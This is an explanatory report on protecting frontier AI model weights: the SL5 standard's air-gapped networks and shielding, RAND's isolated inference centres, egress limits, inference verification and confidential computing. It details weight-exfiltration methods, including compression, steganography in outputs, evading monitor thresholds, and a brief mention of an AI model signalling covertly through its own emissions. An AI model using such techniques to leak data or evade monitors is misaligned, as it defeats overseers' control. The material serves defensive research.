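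The second part of the case is that some security requirements take years to meet. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers, wrote the first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* around these requirements. Chip makers have to include security features before they send a design to the factory, and builders have to put radio shielding into the walls. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. In May 2025 Thiergart thought the effort was about three years late. She estimated from informal contact with frontier developers that most were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3.

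Some isolation measures can be added later, despite the claim that isolation cannot. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes adding cheap enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise hardware inspections to an existing guarded data centre. It estimates that the materials would cost less than 1 percent as much as the computing cluster. That estimate comes from a three-week research sprint, and the proposal was designed to verify how rivals use their chips rather than to prevent theft. Nevo's own plan would also begin by checking whether existing facilities could be converted. The argument for starting early is strongest for chips, which nobody can redesign after delivery, and for site layout.

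### The network in the SL5 standard

Version 0.1 of the standard, published in March 2026, is an overlay of 43 controls from ten families of NIST SP 800-53. It covers only measures with long lead times, and the Task Force plans to add the rest later. The acknowledgements include the head of security at OpenAI and a deputy head at Anthropic, with a note that being listed doesn't imply endorsement.

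The Task Force's design is mainly for a developer whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. The Task Force assumes that such a developer would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This assumption matters because the design allows no public access.

Under the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, all protected work takes place on the SL5 Network, which is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. A remote attacker therefore can't log in with a stolen password or exploit a flaw in a public-facing server. Malware that gets in some other way can't receive instructions over the internet or send files out.

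An air gap doesn't stop malware that people carry in. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an isolated Iranian nuclear plant, and investigators believe it arrived on removable drives or contractors' equipment. An AI developer needs a steady supply of new training data and code, which could also carry an attack. Under the standard, all outside data must be held in a physically separate staging area and screened automatically, and people review what the screening flags. The Task Force concedes that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers and that a fix would need a research breakthrough.

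The SL5 Network contains smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves, which hold the most valuable models and the machines that work directly on the weights. Most researchers and experimental programs don't need the weights, so they stay outside and send requests to the model. Only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. An intruder who takes over a researcher's workstation can therefore query the model but not copy it. Hardware also caps the flow of data out of each enclave, in case all other defences fail.

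Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. If a developer wants to move more data than the cap allows, such as a whole model, someone has to carry it on encrypted physical media. This is deliberately inconvenient, because a cable fast enough to move a model legitimately is also fast enough for a thief to steal one. Guards can watch a courier, and anyone who steals the drive still needs the encryption key.

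The rest of the SL5 Network can span several sites, including an office in San Francisco, connected by encrypted links. At each end of a link, the developer installs at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers. If a spy agency knows of a flaw in one manufacturer's device, or has planted one, the other device still encrypts the traffic. But a network with links between cities is less isolated than a single building with no data cable leaving it. The Task Force lists as an open question whether long-distance links can be secured against states, even with several devices in series.

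### Walls, emissions and building systems

The Task Force's building requirements draw on the rules that US intelligence agencies apply to rooms for their most sensitive secrets. The protected area, called a red zone, has an unbroken shell of walls, floor and ceiling, with soundproofing and no windows unless a safety code requires them. Motion sensors cover the inside. If secret material is kept in the open rather than in locked containers, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes.

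Every entrance to a red zone is a vestibule with two interlocking doors. The second opens only after the first has closed and the system has identified the person inside. Sensors check that only one person has entered. This stops an intruder from slipping in behind an employee and makes it harder for someone to use a borrowed badge. Few people can enter without an escort, and at least two authorised people must always be present.

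Spies can also collect information without entering a data centre. Changing currents in a circuit give off faint radio waves, and a chip's power draw varies with its calculations. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that inexpensive equipment could pick up a computer screen's emissions from some distance away and reconstruct the picture. The standard therefore requires radio shielding around the red zone, a ban on wireless devices, and dedicated equipment that conditions the power supply so that nobody can infer the machines' activity from the power line. Machines that process the most valuable models also need shielded racks that reduce signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. The racks also guard against an AI model that might vary its own emissions to communicate covertly.

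Emissions are a poor way to steal a whole model. MIRI considers a defence acceptable if it limits possible covert traffic to a few thousand bits a second, and at 8,000 bits a second a one-terabyte file would take over 30 years to send. But the same channel could carry an encryption key, which is typically 256 bits long, in a fraction of a second, and a spy with the key could read an encrypted drive stolen from a courier. Shielding therefore mainly protects keys and other short secrets, including research ideas that fit in a few lines of code.

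Attackers can also get in through the power and cooling systems, which have their own control computers that suppliers often want to maintain remotely. In 2013 criminals got into the network of Target, a US retailer, with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. In an AI data centre, an intruder could also stop the cooling and force the servers to shut down. An air gap protects these controls from remote attack only if they have no outside connection either. Isolation also keeps attackers on the internet from reaching the management controllers that can restart a server or change its startup settings, but an intruder already on the internal network could still reach them. The standard therefore also requires AI chips to reject unsigned firmware, even from someone who controls the server.

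The size of AI data centres makes them harder to isolate. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports an estimate that the Project Rainier site in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, draws 751 megawatts. Any rack that uses more than 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling, so pipes would have to pass through the shielding of thousands of racks without letting signals escape. The Task Force has not decided how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression systems that several red zones share, or whether each enclave needs its own building, its own room or only its own racks.

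Isolating a data centre does not protect it from bombs, and data centres are large buildings at known addresses. Help Net Security reports that Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026. Debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, and the attacks caused regional outages. Iran later threatened a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates but did not strike it. A developer that moves everything into one exceptionally secure site reduces the risk of theft but loses more if someone destroys the site.

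### RAND's data centre for finished models

Training is the hardest activity to isolate because researchers keep changing the software and bringing in data. Running a finished model, called inference, requires much less of both. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that only do inference. These facilities would mainly use partitions, one-way data links and formally verified protocols.

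Partitions divide the system into compartments with narrow connections, so an intruder who takes over one compartment doesn't automatically control the next. The one-way links, called data diodes, physically restrict data to one direction. A typical diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. No data can travel backwards, even if an attacker controls the computers at both ends, because the receiving end has no light source.

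Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input, while testing checks only the inputs somebody thought to try. Researchers spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, an operating system kernel of under 10,000 lines. No one could do the same for billions of lines, so the designers have to remove every feature the facility can do without, then verify the small components that control what crosses between compartments.

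Comer, who works at RAND, and Young similarly designed a facility with fixed software, no networking, tightly restricted physical deliveries and few people on site, for work that can tolerate delays and interruptions. They compared it to a factory, which receives specified inputs and ships specified products. They first decided which losses the facility had to prevent, rather than starting from a list of threats, and then removed every step and feature that its purpose didn't require.

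Suppose an intelligence analyst wants a model in such a facility to compare two long reports. The path below is reconstructed from the components RAND names, and a real facility could arrange them differently.

1. The analyst enters the request at a terminal in a guarded office. A gateway converts it to plain text in a fixed format with a maximum length, which removes hidden attachments and programs.
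2. A data diode carries the text into the facility. The sender can't receive a confirmation, so it sends extra data that allows the other side to repair transmission errors.
3. A small, formally verified program checks the format and discards anything irregular. This blocks malformed messages, which attackers commonly use to make a program run their code.
4. The model processes the request in its own compartment. The software there is fixed, so an intruder can't install a tool remotely, and the weights stay where they are.
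5. A second verified program checks the format and length of the answer and counts how much data has left.
6. Another diode carries the answer out to the analyst. Nobody outside can use this link to send commands in.

Together the two diodes allow two-way communication, so the facility is not completely cut off, and its safety depends on the checks at steps 3 and 5. A program can prove that a request is in the right format but not that it is harmless, so a well-formed request may still manipulate the model. An attacker who gained control of the model's compartment could also hide fragments of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Any proof also depends on the specification being right and on the hardware running the program correctly.

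RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would make isolated data centres unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Many commercial users now expect a model to browse the web or operate their software, which a model in such a facility could not do. Updating the model would require a controlled delivery to the site.

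RAND also claims that developers could build these facilities today with proven technology. Its 2024 estimate of about five years was for models connected to the internet, and the new design avoids that problem by disconnecting them. Data diodes and formal verification have each been used for years, but nobody has publicly shown them working together to protect a frontier model. RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step.

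### The effect on training and research

The restrictions would probably most affect a developer that trains one model across several sites. When training a very large model, chips can exchange a terabyte or more of results after each training step, thousands of times a day. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would require enclaves at different sites to exchange that much data by courier, and the Task Force acknowledges that such training may become infeasible.

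It offers one speculative workaround for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Each site would train separately, and couriers would carry the accumulated corrections between sites once a day. No one has shown that a frontier model trained this way would be as good. A simpler answer is to train at one very large site. Project Rainier already has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, according to an estimate reported by Help Net Security, so using a single site doesn't have to mean training a small model. But relying on one site does limit a developer whose competitors can combine several.

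Research would slow down too. Thiergart said that the strict compartments usual in government programmes, where staff know only what their own task requires, would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She also doubted that leading engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. The standard's separate area for experiments partly addresses the first problem, and its secure offices address the second. However, researchers who study a model's internal workings, including those trying to find out whether it is safe, often examine the weights by trial and error. They would be among the people most affected, because the standard would require them to submit each program for testing and signing first.

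Nevo answers the general complaint about delay by arguing that the United States should develop the means of reaching SL5 without necessarily using all of them at once, and that having this option doesn't in itself slow anyone down. That is true of research into better locks and chips, but waiting to use an enclave only postpones the burden of working inside one. A company that has never worked this way would also have to change its practices within the Task Force's six months, probably when its newest model had just become unusually valuable.

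Selling access to models is a more serious obstacle. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether developers could continue inference at SL5, and RAND's design suggests that they could for a few specialised users. A developer that also sells the same model to the public needs copies on connected servers, and a thief would target those. Isolation therefore protects a model only while the developer keeps every copy inside the isolated data centre. That could still be worthwhile for a model that does AI research internally, or for the months before a release. Nevo suggests that a small secure facility could also house a model in an emergency, if the model proves critical after training. Moving the model would be too late if someone had already copied the weights.

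The cost of all this is poorly known. Nevo expects full-scale facilities to need tens of billions of dollars, which is one reason he proposes that the government own them and run them with private partners, as it does the national laboratories. But any large AI data centre is expensive, as the $30 billion project in the Emirates illustrates, and his figure doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of buildings and chips. MIRI's estimate of under 1 percent covers only materials for one group of defences and excludes guards, inspections and lost time. If that estimate is roughly right, shielding is a small part of the expense, and most of the burden comes from slower research and customers the developer can't serve, neither of which has a good published estimate.

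### Whether any data centre can keep out a determined state

Some security practitioners think the aim is unrealistic because chips have to process the weights, people have to repair the machines, and new parts have to be delivered. They argue that a state with enough time can bribe an engineer, tamper with a delivery or use a method known only to its own agencies. RAND's 2024 list of attack methods includes a military takeover. The record of government secrecy partly supports this pessimism. US intelligence agencies use isolated networks, guarded rooms and vetted staff, but Edward Snowden, a contractor with legitimate access, took a large number of classified files in 2013.

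The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes a level of protection that "could plausibly thwart" a top-priority operation, which is much weaker than a guarantee. A model also loses value as better ones appear, so the defences may only need to hold for a year or two. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has a 60 percent chance each year of stealing a model from a connected facility and a 20 percent chance of stealing it from an isolated one. Over two years, the chance of theft would be 84 percent at the connected facility and 36 percent at the isolated one. A government might think the isolated facility well worth building for that reduction in risk, even though a sceptic could fairly call it insecure.

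A more practical objection is that companies won't implement the isolation properly. Practitioners who have worked on high-security systems recall customers who asked for the strongest protection, rejected the isolation it required, and then bought something weaker and treated it as equivalent. The first version of the standard leaves room for this because the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager can certify that a facility meets the rules. The Task Force lists as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. A developer under commercial pressure could make one exception for a supplier's maintenance link and another for a large data transfer, and still describe its network as isolated.

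Outside testing would provide better evidence than certificates. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems with zero-days, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials. If the agencies repeatedly failed, a foreign agency might still succeed, but a developer would learn much more than from an audit. The exercises would first need a suitable facility to test. Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states, and there is still no public evidence of a commercial developer operating at SL5. He wants the government to conduct a feasibility study and then set up small pilots that run models but don't train them, which would give the agencies a real target before full-scale construction begins.

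## The case for limiting what can leave the servers

A developer that sells access to a model has to keep copies of it on connected servers, so it cannot protect those copies with an air gap. Some security researchers therefore assume that an intruder has already taken over one of these servers and can read the weights. They want to make copying so slow that the security team catches the intruder or the model becomes outdated before the copy is complete. Their main tool is the egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a system in a given time.

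An egress limit caps how much data can leave a server, to rule out quick thefts of model weights, which often take up a terabyte or more. A server that answers customers mostly sends out text, which takes up little space, so a low cap need not interfere with its normal work. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, point out that such a server's job is also narrow and largely predictable, so unusual output is easier to recognise. In their analysis, a theft that finishes within minutes is over before anyone can react. One that takes weeks gives the security team time to intervene, and one that takes years may deliver a model that nobody wants any more.

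### How long a theft takes

The time a thief needs is

T = S / (c × r)

where S is the size of the weights, c is the factor by which the thief can compress them, and r is the rate at which data can leave unnoticed. The table applies the formula to an illustrative model of one terabyte.

| Rate at which data leaves | Compression | Time to remove the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | None | About 13 minutes |
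| 1 megabyte per second | None | 11.6 days |
| 1 megabyte per second | 16-fold | About 17 hours |

Data-centre connections commonly run at ten gigabits per second. Capping the connection at one megabyte per second makes data theft 1,250 times slower, and if separate hardware enforces the cap, no flaw in the server's software can remove it.

The cap only sets a maximum for r. If customers' answers fill most of the permitted traffic, a thief who wants to stay hidden can use only what is left. The cap also has to cover the whole facility, because an intruder who controlled 1,000 servers, each with its own allowance of one megabyte per second, could copy the model out in about 17 minutes.

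### What compression does to the estimate

Developers often compress their models to run them more cheaply, typically by a factor of up to four. The need for the compressed version to run fast limits how much they can compress it. A thief can accept a version that needs expensive repairs before it works, since the repairs cost far less than training a model from scratch. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much smaller the weights could get under this looser requirement. They compressed two small open models from the Qwen2 family, trained them briefly to repair the damage, and measured their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 percent.

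| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

Brown and colleagues conclude that thieves could compress weights 16-fold to 100-fold with minimal loss, and so finish stealing them in days instead of months. Their results support the lower end of that range better than the upper end. The 16-fold figure comes from compressing the smaller model to 1.15 bits per weight, which is closer to 14-fold and would lengthen the 17 hours in the example to about 20. The compressed model lost under two points on the exam, but it became worse at predicting ordinary text, giving the correct next token (usually a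 word or part of one) about a third less probability on average. Neither measure shows whether a compressed model could still carry out a long programming task, which is probably what a thief would want from a frontier model.

The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression. However, Brown and colleagues gave it only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison doesn't show that large models resist compression. They suspect that larger models are easier to compress. When they compressed Llama-3-70B, a model ten times larger, the weights stayed close to their original values down to 0.1 bits each, a 160-fold reduction. At that rate, the terabyte in the example would leave in under two hours. But they lacked the computing power to check whether the compressed Llama could still answer questions, and small errors in the weights don't guarantee good answers.

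If a developer already stores each weight in one byte instead of two, reducing it to 1.15 bits shrinks the model only sevenfold, and the theft in the example takes about 40 hours. A cautious developer should still plan for 16-fold compression or more, because it has to set its limits in advance and thieves can use better techniques published later.

Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to compress by adding a penalty during training. This increased the compressed size by only 3 to 10 percent, which would add an hour or two to a 17-hour theft. They had more success with a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records which server held the copy and when. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without error after further training. The mark could help a developer prove that a model is stolen and work out where it leaked, but it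 doesn't slow a theft. They did not test it against a thief who tries to remove it.

### Checking answers for hidden data

A developer can't set the egress limit below what its customers need. Brown and colleagues assumed a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, which comes to three terabytes a day. A cap at that level would still let a thief who took over the whole output remove a terabyte in eight hours. The thief would have to disguise the data, since strings of random characters would stand out, but steganography can hide information in text that reads normally, and filters that look for odd wording can miss it.

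Inference verification narrows this remaining channel by checking whether the answers are the ones the model should have given. In the design by Rinberg and colleagues, it works in three steps:

1. A gateway between the server and its customers records every request and answer, together with the model version and the seed, a number that fixes the random choices in the answer.
2. A separate, trusted server runs the model again on a random sample of the recorded requests.
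3. Software compares the results token by token, and the security team investigates large discrepancies.

The seed makes the comparison possible. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software then picks one partly at random so that the answers vary. In a common method, it picks the token with the highest value of

score / temperature + noise

where the temperature is a setting that controls how varied the answers are, and the noise is a random-looking number that the software calculates from the seed. Anyone with the same model, text and seed should therefore get the same token. An intruder who swaps tokens to encode stolen data departs from this expected sequence, even if every sentence still makes sense.

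Checking an answer takes less compute than producing it. The model normally writes one token at a time, but the checker already has the complete answer and can process all its positions in a single pass, which uses the chips several times more efficiently. The checker can also work from a random sample. If one answer in 100 carried hidden data, a sample of about 460 would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, however many answers the service sent out that day, though the checker would still have to recognise it.

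Rinberg and colleagues describe a game between a thief who controls the server and a warden who inspects what leaves it. The thief receives a long string of random bits, which stands for the weights, and must write an answer from which an accomplice outside can recover the string. The warden knows the seed and blocks any answer that departs too far from what the model should have written. The thief wins if the answer gets through and the accomplice recovers every bit. A warden is secure if it rarely blocks honest answers and no thief can win noticeably more often than an accomplice would by guessing.

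This limits how much any hiding technique can convey, including techniques nobody has invented yet. If the warden would accept any of k tokens at a position, the thief's choice among them conveys at most log₂ k bits, which is zero for one token and one bit for two. The sum over all positions is the most an answer can carry. Without a warden, the thief could choose any token in the model's vocabulary and convey about 16 bits per token. Rinberg and colleagues found that only about 2 percent of positions left a real choice. If each of those offered two tokens, an answer could carry an average of 0.02 bits per token, roughly a thousandth as much.

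### Why honest servers also produce mismatches

The warden can't insist on an exact match, because even uncompromised machines don't always reproduce their own results. Computers round after each calculation, so the order of the calculations can affect the total. Suppose a machine rounds to the nearest whole number. Adding 0.4 to 1,000, then adding another 0.4, gives 1,000, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1, and then 1,001. AI chips process many customers' requests together and add numbers in a different order depending on how busy they are. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have nearly equal scores.

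Rinberg and colleagues measured this by sending the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times. At about 95 percent of the points in the texts, all the answers that had been identical so far continued with the same token. At most of the other points, they split between two tokens. When the researchers repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B on their own machines, the share of points without a split rose to 99.8 percent. Much of the noise in a commercial service therefore seems to come from changing loads and differences between machines, which a developer can partly control.

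In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) treat verification as a statistical test of whether a mismatch comes from harmless numerical noise or a real departure from the agreed model or settings. Besides theft, the test can reveal software faults or a provider that quietly runs a cheaper version of a model. Rinberg and colleagues report that about 300 tokens of output are enough for it to identify a model whose weights have been rounded to four bits.

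### How much the check slows a thief

To estimate the remaining channel, Rinberg and colleagues ran four open models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights on 500 prompts from real chats, with answers of up to 500 tokens. They calculated how likely each token was under the recorded seed, then checked how highly the model had ranked the unlikely ones before noise was added. They classed an unlikely token as suspicious if it was among the model's top few choices and as dangerous if it ranked lower. The second check was necessary because the first gave the worst possible score to about 0.1 percent of honestly generated tokens from the largest model.

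For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method cut the information a thief could send out in the text to less than 0.5 percent of what the text could otherwise carry, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. Stealing the terabyte model in the example, with 16-fold compression and at one megabyte per second, would take about 145 days instead of 17 hours.

The false-positive rate is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as under 1 percent in the abstract but as 0.01 percent in their list of contributions. The rate applies to single tokens. If errors were independent, an honest answer of 500 tokens would have a 99 percent chance of at least one false alarm at a rate of 1 percent, and a 5 percent chance at 0.01 percent.

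Slowing a theft to 145 days helps only if someone is looking for the thief. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed chance p of detection each day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If the security team has a 1 percent chance of noticing each day, slowing the theft from 17 hours to 145 days cuts the thief's chance of success from over 99 percent to about 23 percent. If the daily chance is only 0.1 percent, the thief still succeeds about 87 percent of the time. Slowing a theft and detecting it are therefore more valuable together, and a developer that pays for only one of them gets much less than half the benefit.

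### What the check takes for granted

The bound of 0.5 percent is a calculation from ordinary chat prompts, and Rinberg and colleagues did not stage a theft. They acknowledge that a thief might find prompts that produce many more near-ties. The bound also holds only under several conditions:

- The thief has no other way out, such as varying the timing of the answers or carrying away a disk.
- The checking server is honest, and nobody can use it to leak the weights.
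- The log is complete, and nobody can alter it.
- The thief can't predict which answers the server will check.
- The thief can't choose or influence the seed.
- Every outgoing answer belongs to a request that came in.

An experienced security team could arrange most of these. An uncompromised checking server is the hardest to guarantee, because an intruder who took over the main servers may be able to take over the checker in the same way. Rinberg and colleagues suggest isolating it, giving different engineers control of it, or running a version of the software from before the intrusion. The checker has the drawback of holding another full copy of the weights, but it needs to send out little more than its verdicts, so the operator can give it a far lower egress limit than a server that sends responses to customers.

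The tests covered only the standard way of producing text, but many commercial services use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any sufficiently likely draft, which would give a thief more tokens to choose from unless the checker also verified the drafts. The method also does not protect against distillation, because the copier wants the answers that the model should give.

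### A test against simulated thieves

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested verification on simulated attacks in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. They concentrated on patient attackers, who alter too few tokens to be detected from any single answer. Checking each answer separately also makes a false alarm almost certain if the monitor runs for long enough, even when false alarms are rare.

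Their monitor therefore accumulates evidence over many answers. It starts with a score of 1 and, after each answer, multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that numerical noise doesn't easily explain and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. If q is one in ten, for instance, the strongest reaction the method allows multiplies the score by 5.5 after a suspicious answer and halves it after a clean one. The full monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for what counts as suspicious, and raises the alarm when the average reaches 200. The mathematics guarantee that an honest server has at most a 1 percent chance of ever setting off the alarm, however long the monitor runs, provided that its customers' requests and its software stay similar to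 those in the calibration data.

The researchers tested this on four open models with between 3 billion and 32 billion weights, using 1,000 simulated sequences of 250 answers for each setting. The monitor caught a thief who didn't know the seed every time, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, with no false alarms. A thief who knew the seed could make changes only where two tokens were nearly tied, which made the thief much harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor always caught this thief at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model behind the 0.5 percent result, it never did so within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. Honest runs of that model already produced more of the mismatches that would otherwise look suspicious.

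Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also turned the 2025 method into a simple alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. The alarm missed the thief who didn't know the seed and flagged nearly every honest sequence. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Rinberg and colleagues, who left each operator to decide how to combine the scores, but it shows that this choice matters as much as the scores.

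The undetected thief extracted only 0.03 bits per token, so removing the terabyte model would take over 16 trillion tokens of output, even after 16-fold compression. This rate is consistent with the 2025 bound, since it is about 0.2 percent of what a token could carry without a check. As with radio emissions, short secrets are much harder to protect than whole models. At the same rate, removing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each.

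### Anthropic's egress limits

Anthropic announced egress limits in May 2025 along with its ASL-3 protections, which are safeguards for models that might help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the limits restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold model weights. The company described them as preliminary and more experimental than its other new controls, many of which follow established practice. It expected to lower the permitted rates over time until removing a model undetected became very difficult, even for an intruder who had compromised a large part of its systems.

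Limiting outgoing data helped Anthropic even before the limits were low enough to stop an attacker. To set a limit, its engineers had to find out which data were leaving its systems and why, and the company reported that this helped it detect and respond to intrusions. It also presented the limits as preparation for moving weights to air-gapped networks, in case that became necessary. A team that had already found and reduced its legitimate outgoing traffic would have much less to change during such a move.

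The announcement gave no rate, so outsiders can't put Anthropic's figure into the formula. The ASL-3 protections as a whole were also not designed to stop states that target the company specifically or insiders with access to the systems that process weights, and Anthropic was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a set of goals it was updating in 2026, the company redacts the public version partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. Redaction makes sense for alarm thresholds, because a thief who knows them can stay just below them. The case for it is less convincing for a hard cap, which slows a thief just as much even if the thief knows it.

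Anthropic has continued to take part in the research through its employee Keri Warr, who co-authored both the 2025 study of inference verification and the 2026 follow-up. Neither study reports that Anthropic uses the method on its own traffic.

A developer that rents its servers may not be able to enforce a limit on outbound data on its own. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay criticising the company, argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its compute provider. A limit set in the developer's software would not stop an administrator at the provider who controls the network equipment. In 2025, Anthropic required partners that host its models to have equivalent security, and gave nine examples, such as multifactor authentication and audit logs. Limits on outbound data were not among them, although the list may not have been complete.

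### Research transfers, richer outputs and smaller models

Research is probably the hardest activity to fit under a low cap. At one megabyte per second, an engineer would need 11.6 days to move a one-terabyte checkpoint to another data centre, as long as a thief would need to steal it. Under weight enclave designs, a courier would carry the checkpoint, but a company that moves checkpoints every day will want a fast connection that is exempt from the cap, and an intruder would then try to use it. The developer could reduce this risk by opening the connection only for approved transfers between known machines, but the approval system would then become a target. There are no published figures on how often researchers at a frontier developer need such exceptions, so it is hard to judge how low a cap they could work under.

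The growth of output is easier to estimate. Brown and colleagues considered a model of 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 terabytes, behind a service with 100 million daily users, and assumed that a thief could use at most one part in 5,000 of the service's output. The table shows what their assumptions imply as the service adds other media.

| What an average user receives each day | Data per user | Time to remove the weights | Time with 32-fold compression |
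|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 kilobytes | About 16 years | About 6 months |
| The same, plus one image | 1.5 megabytes | About 4 months | About 4 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 30 megabytes | About 6 days | About 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 1.2 gigabytes | About 4 hours | About 7 minutes |

The compression in the last column is stronger than any their tests achieved without a clear loss of quality. Even without it, adding speech and video cuts the time a theft would take from years to hours. Brown and colleagues propose keeping the language model on different machines from the software that produces speech and pictures, with a strict limit on the connection between them. The language model then sends out only text, and the large files come from machines that don't hold its weights. This wouldn't work for a model that generates sound or images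 itself, and the published tests of inference verification cover only text. Developers can also compress the outgoing text, an idea Brown and colleagues credit to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and then lower the cap to match.

The defence is weaker for smaller models, because the time in the formula is proportional to model size. Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. With 16-fold compression and a cap of one megabyte per second, an attacker could extract it in about an hour. A check that cut the usable channel to 0.5 percent of that rate would extend this to about nine days. A small model is usually a less attractive target than the developer's best one, but if developers learn to fit the same abilities into fewer weights, they will have to lower their caps to keep the same protection.

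## The case for hardware that hides the weights from its own operator

A developer that rents servers depends on the honesty of the provider's administrators, who can normally read the weights in memory and get around egress limits set in software. Supporters of confidential computing want to end this dependence by using processors that encrypt or isolate data while it is in use, so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The developer would still have to trust the chip makers, but not the provider's staff or software.

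Computing directly on encrypted weights would avoid exposing them in memory, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes the existing methods as too immature for large models. Some part of the machine therefore has to hold the decrypted weights, and designers try to make that part small and hard to reach.

### How the weights reach the chip

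The protected part is called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. The hardware isolates its memory from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that divides a server among tenants), and disables debugging tools that could reveal what the program inside is doing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a developer can deliver a model into a TEE:

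1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage. A key service holds the decryption key and releases it only under set rules.
2. The provider's server starts a small loader program in the TEE. A security component computes a hash of each piece of software as it starts. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The TEE creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays in the TEE, can decrypt it. The hardware then signs a document containing the hashes and the public key. This document is the attestation.
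4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the loader that the developer approved. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the TEE's public key and sends it over.
5. The loader decrypts that key, uses it to decrypt the weights, and passes them to the accelerator.

The provider's machines carry every message in this exchange, but an administrator who copies the messages gets only encrypted data. If the administrator installs a modified loader that saves the weights to disk, the loader's hash changes and the key service does not release the key.

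Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe, so the developer also has to inspect the loader's source code and confirm that the running program was built from it. One way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which two parties compile the code separately and check that the results are identical. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (Anthropic, 2025) describes keeping the loader small and leaving most of the frequently changing software outside it. The loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed and that Anthropic's build system has signed.

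Where the developer keeps the key matters as much as the hardware. The provider's key service is the most convenient place, but using it gives the key to the company that the developer is trying not to trust. It also lets an intruder with the developer's administrator account obtain the weights with one change to the rules for releasing the key. A developer can avoid depending on the provider by running its own key service, but building one securely is difficult. For SL4 and SL5, RAND wants the key to be generated inside the TEE and stay there.

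The developer must also withdraw approval from old loaders. If it replaces a flawed version but leaves the old hash on the approved list, an attacker can start the old version, wait for the key to arrive and exploit the flaw.

### What NVIDIA's hardware protects

The accelerator is a separate device from the server's main processor, so a TEE on the main processor does not automatically cover it. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators have their own confidential mode. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that this mode encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the accelerator, and between accelerators in the same protected group. It also stops unauthorised software from reading the accelerator's memory. It leaves the weights in that memory unencrypted, because the chip reads them constantly and decrypting them each time would slow it too much. Someone who could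 probe the memory directly, or bypass its access control through firmware, might still recover them.

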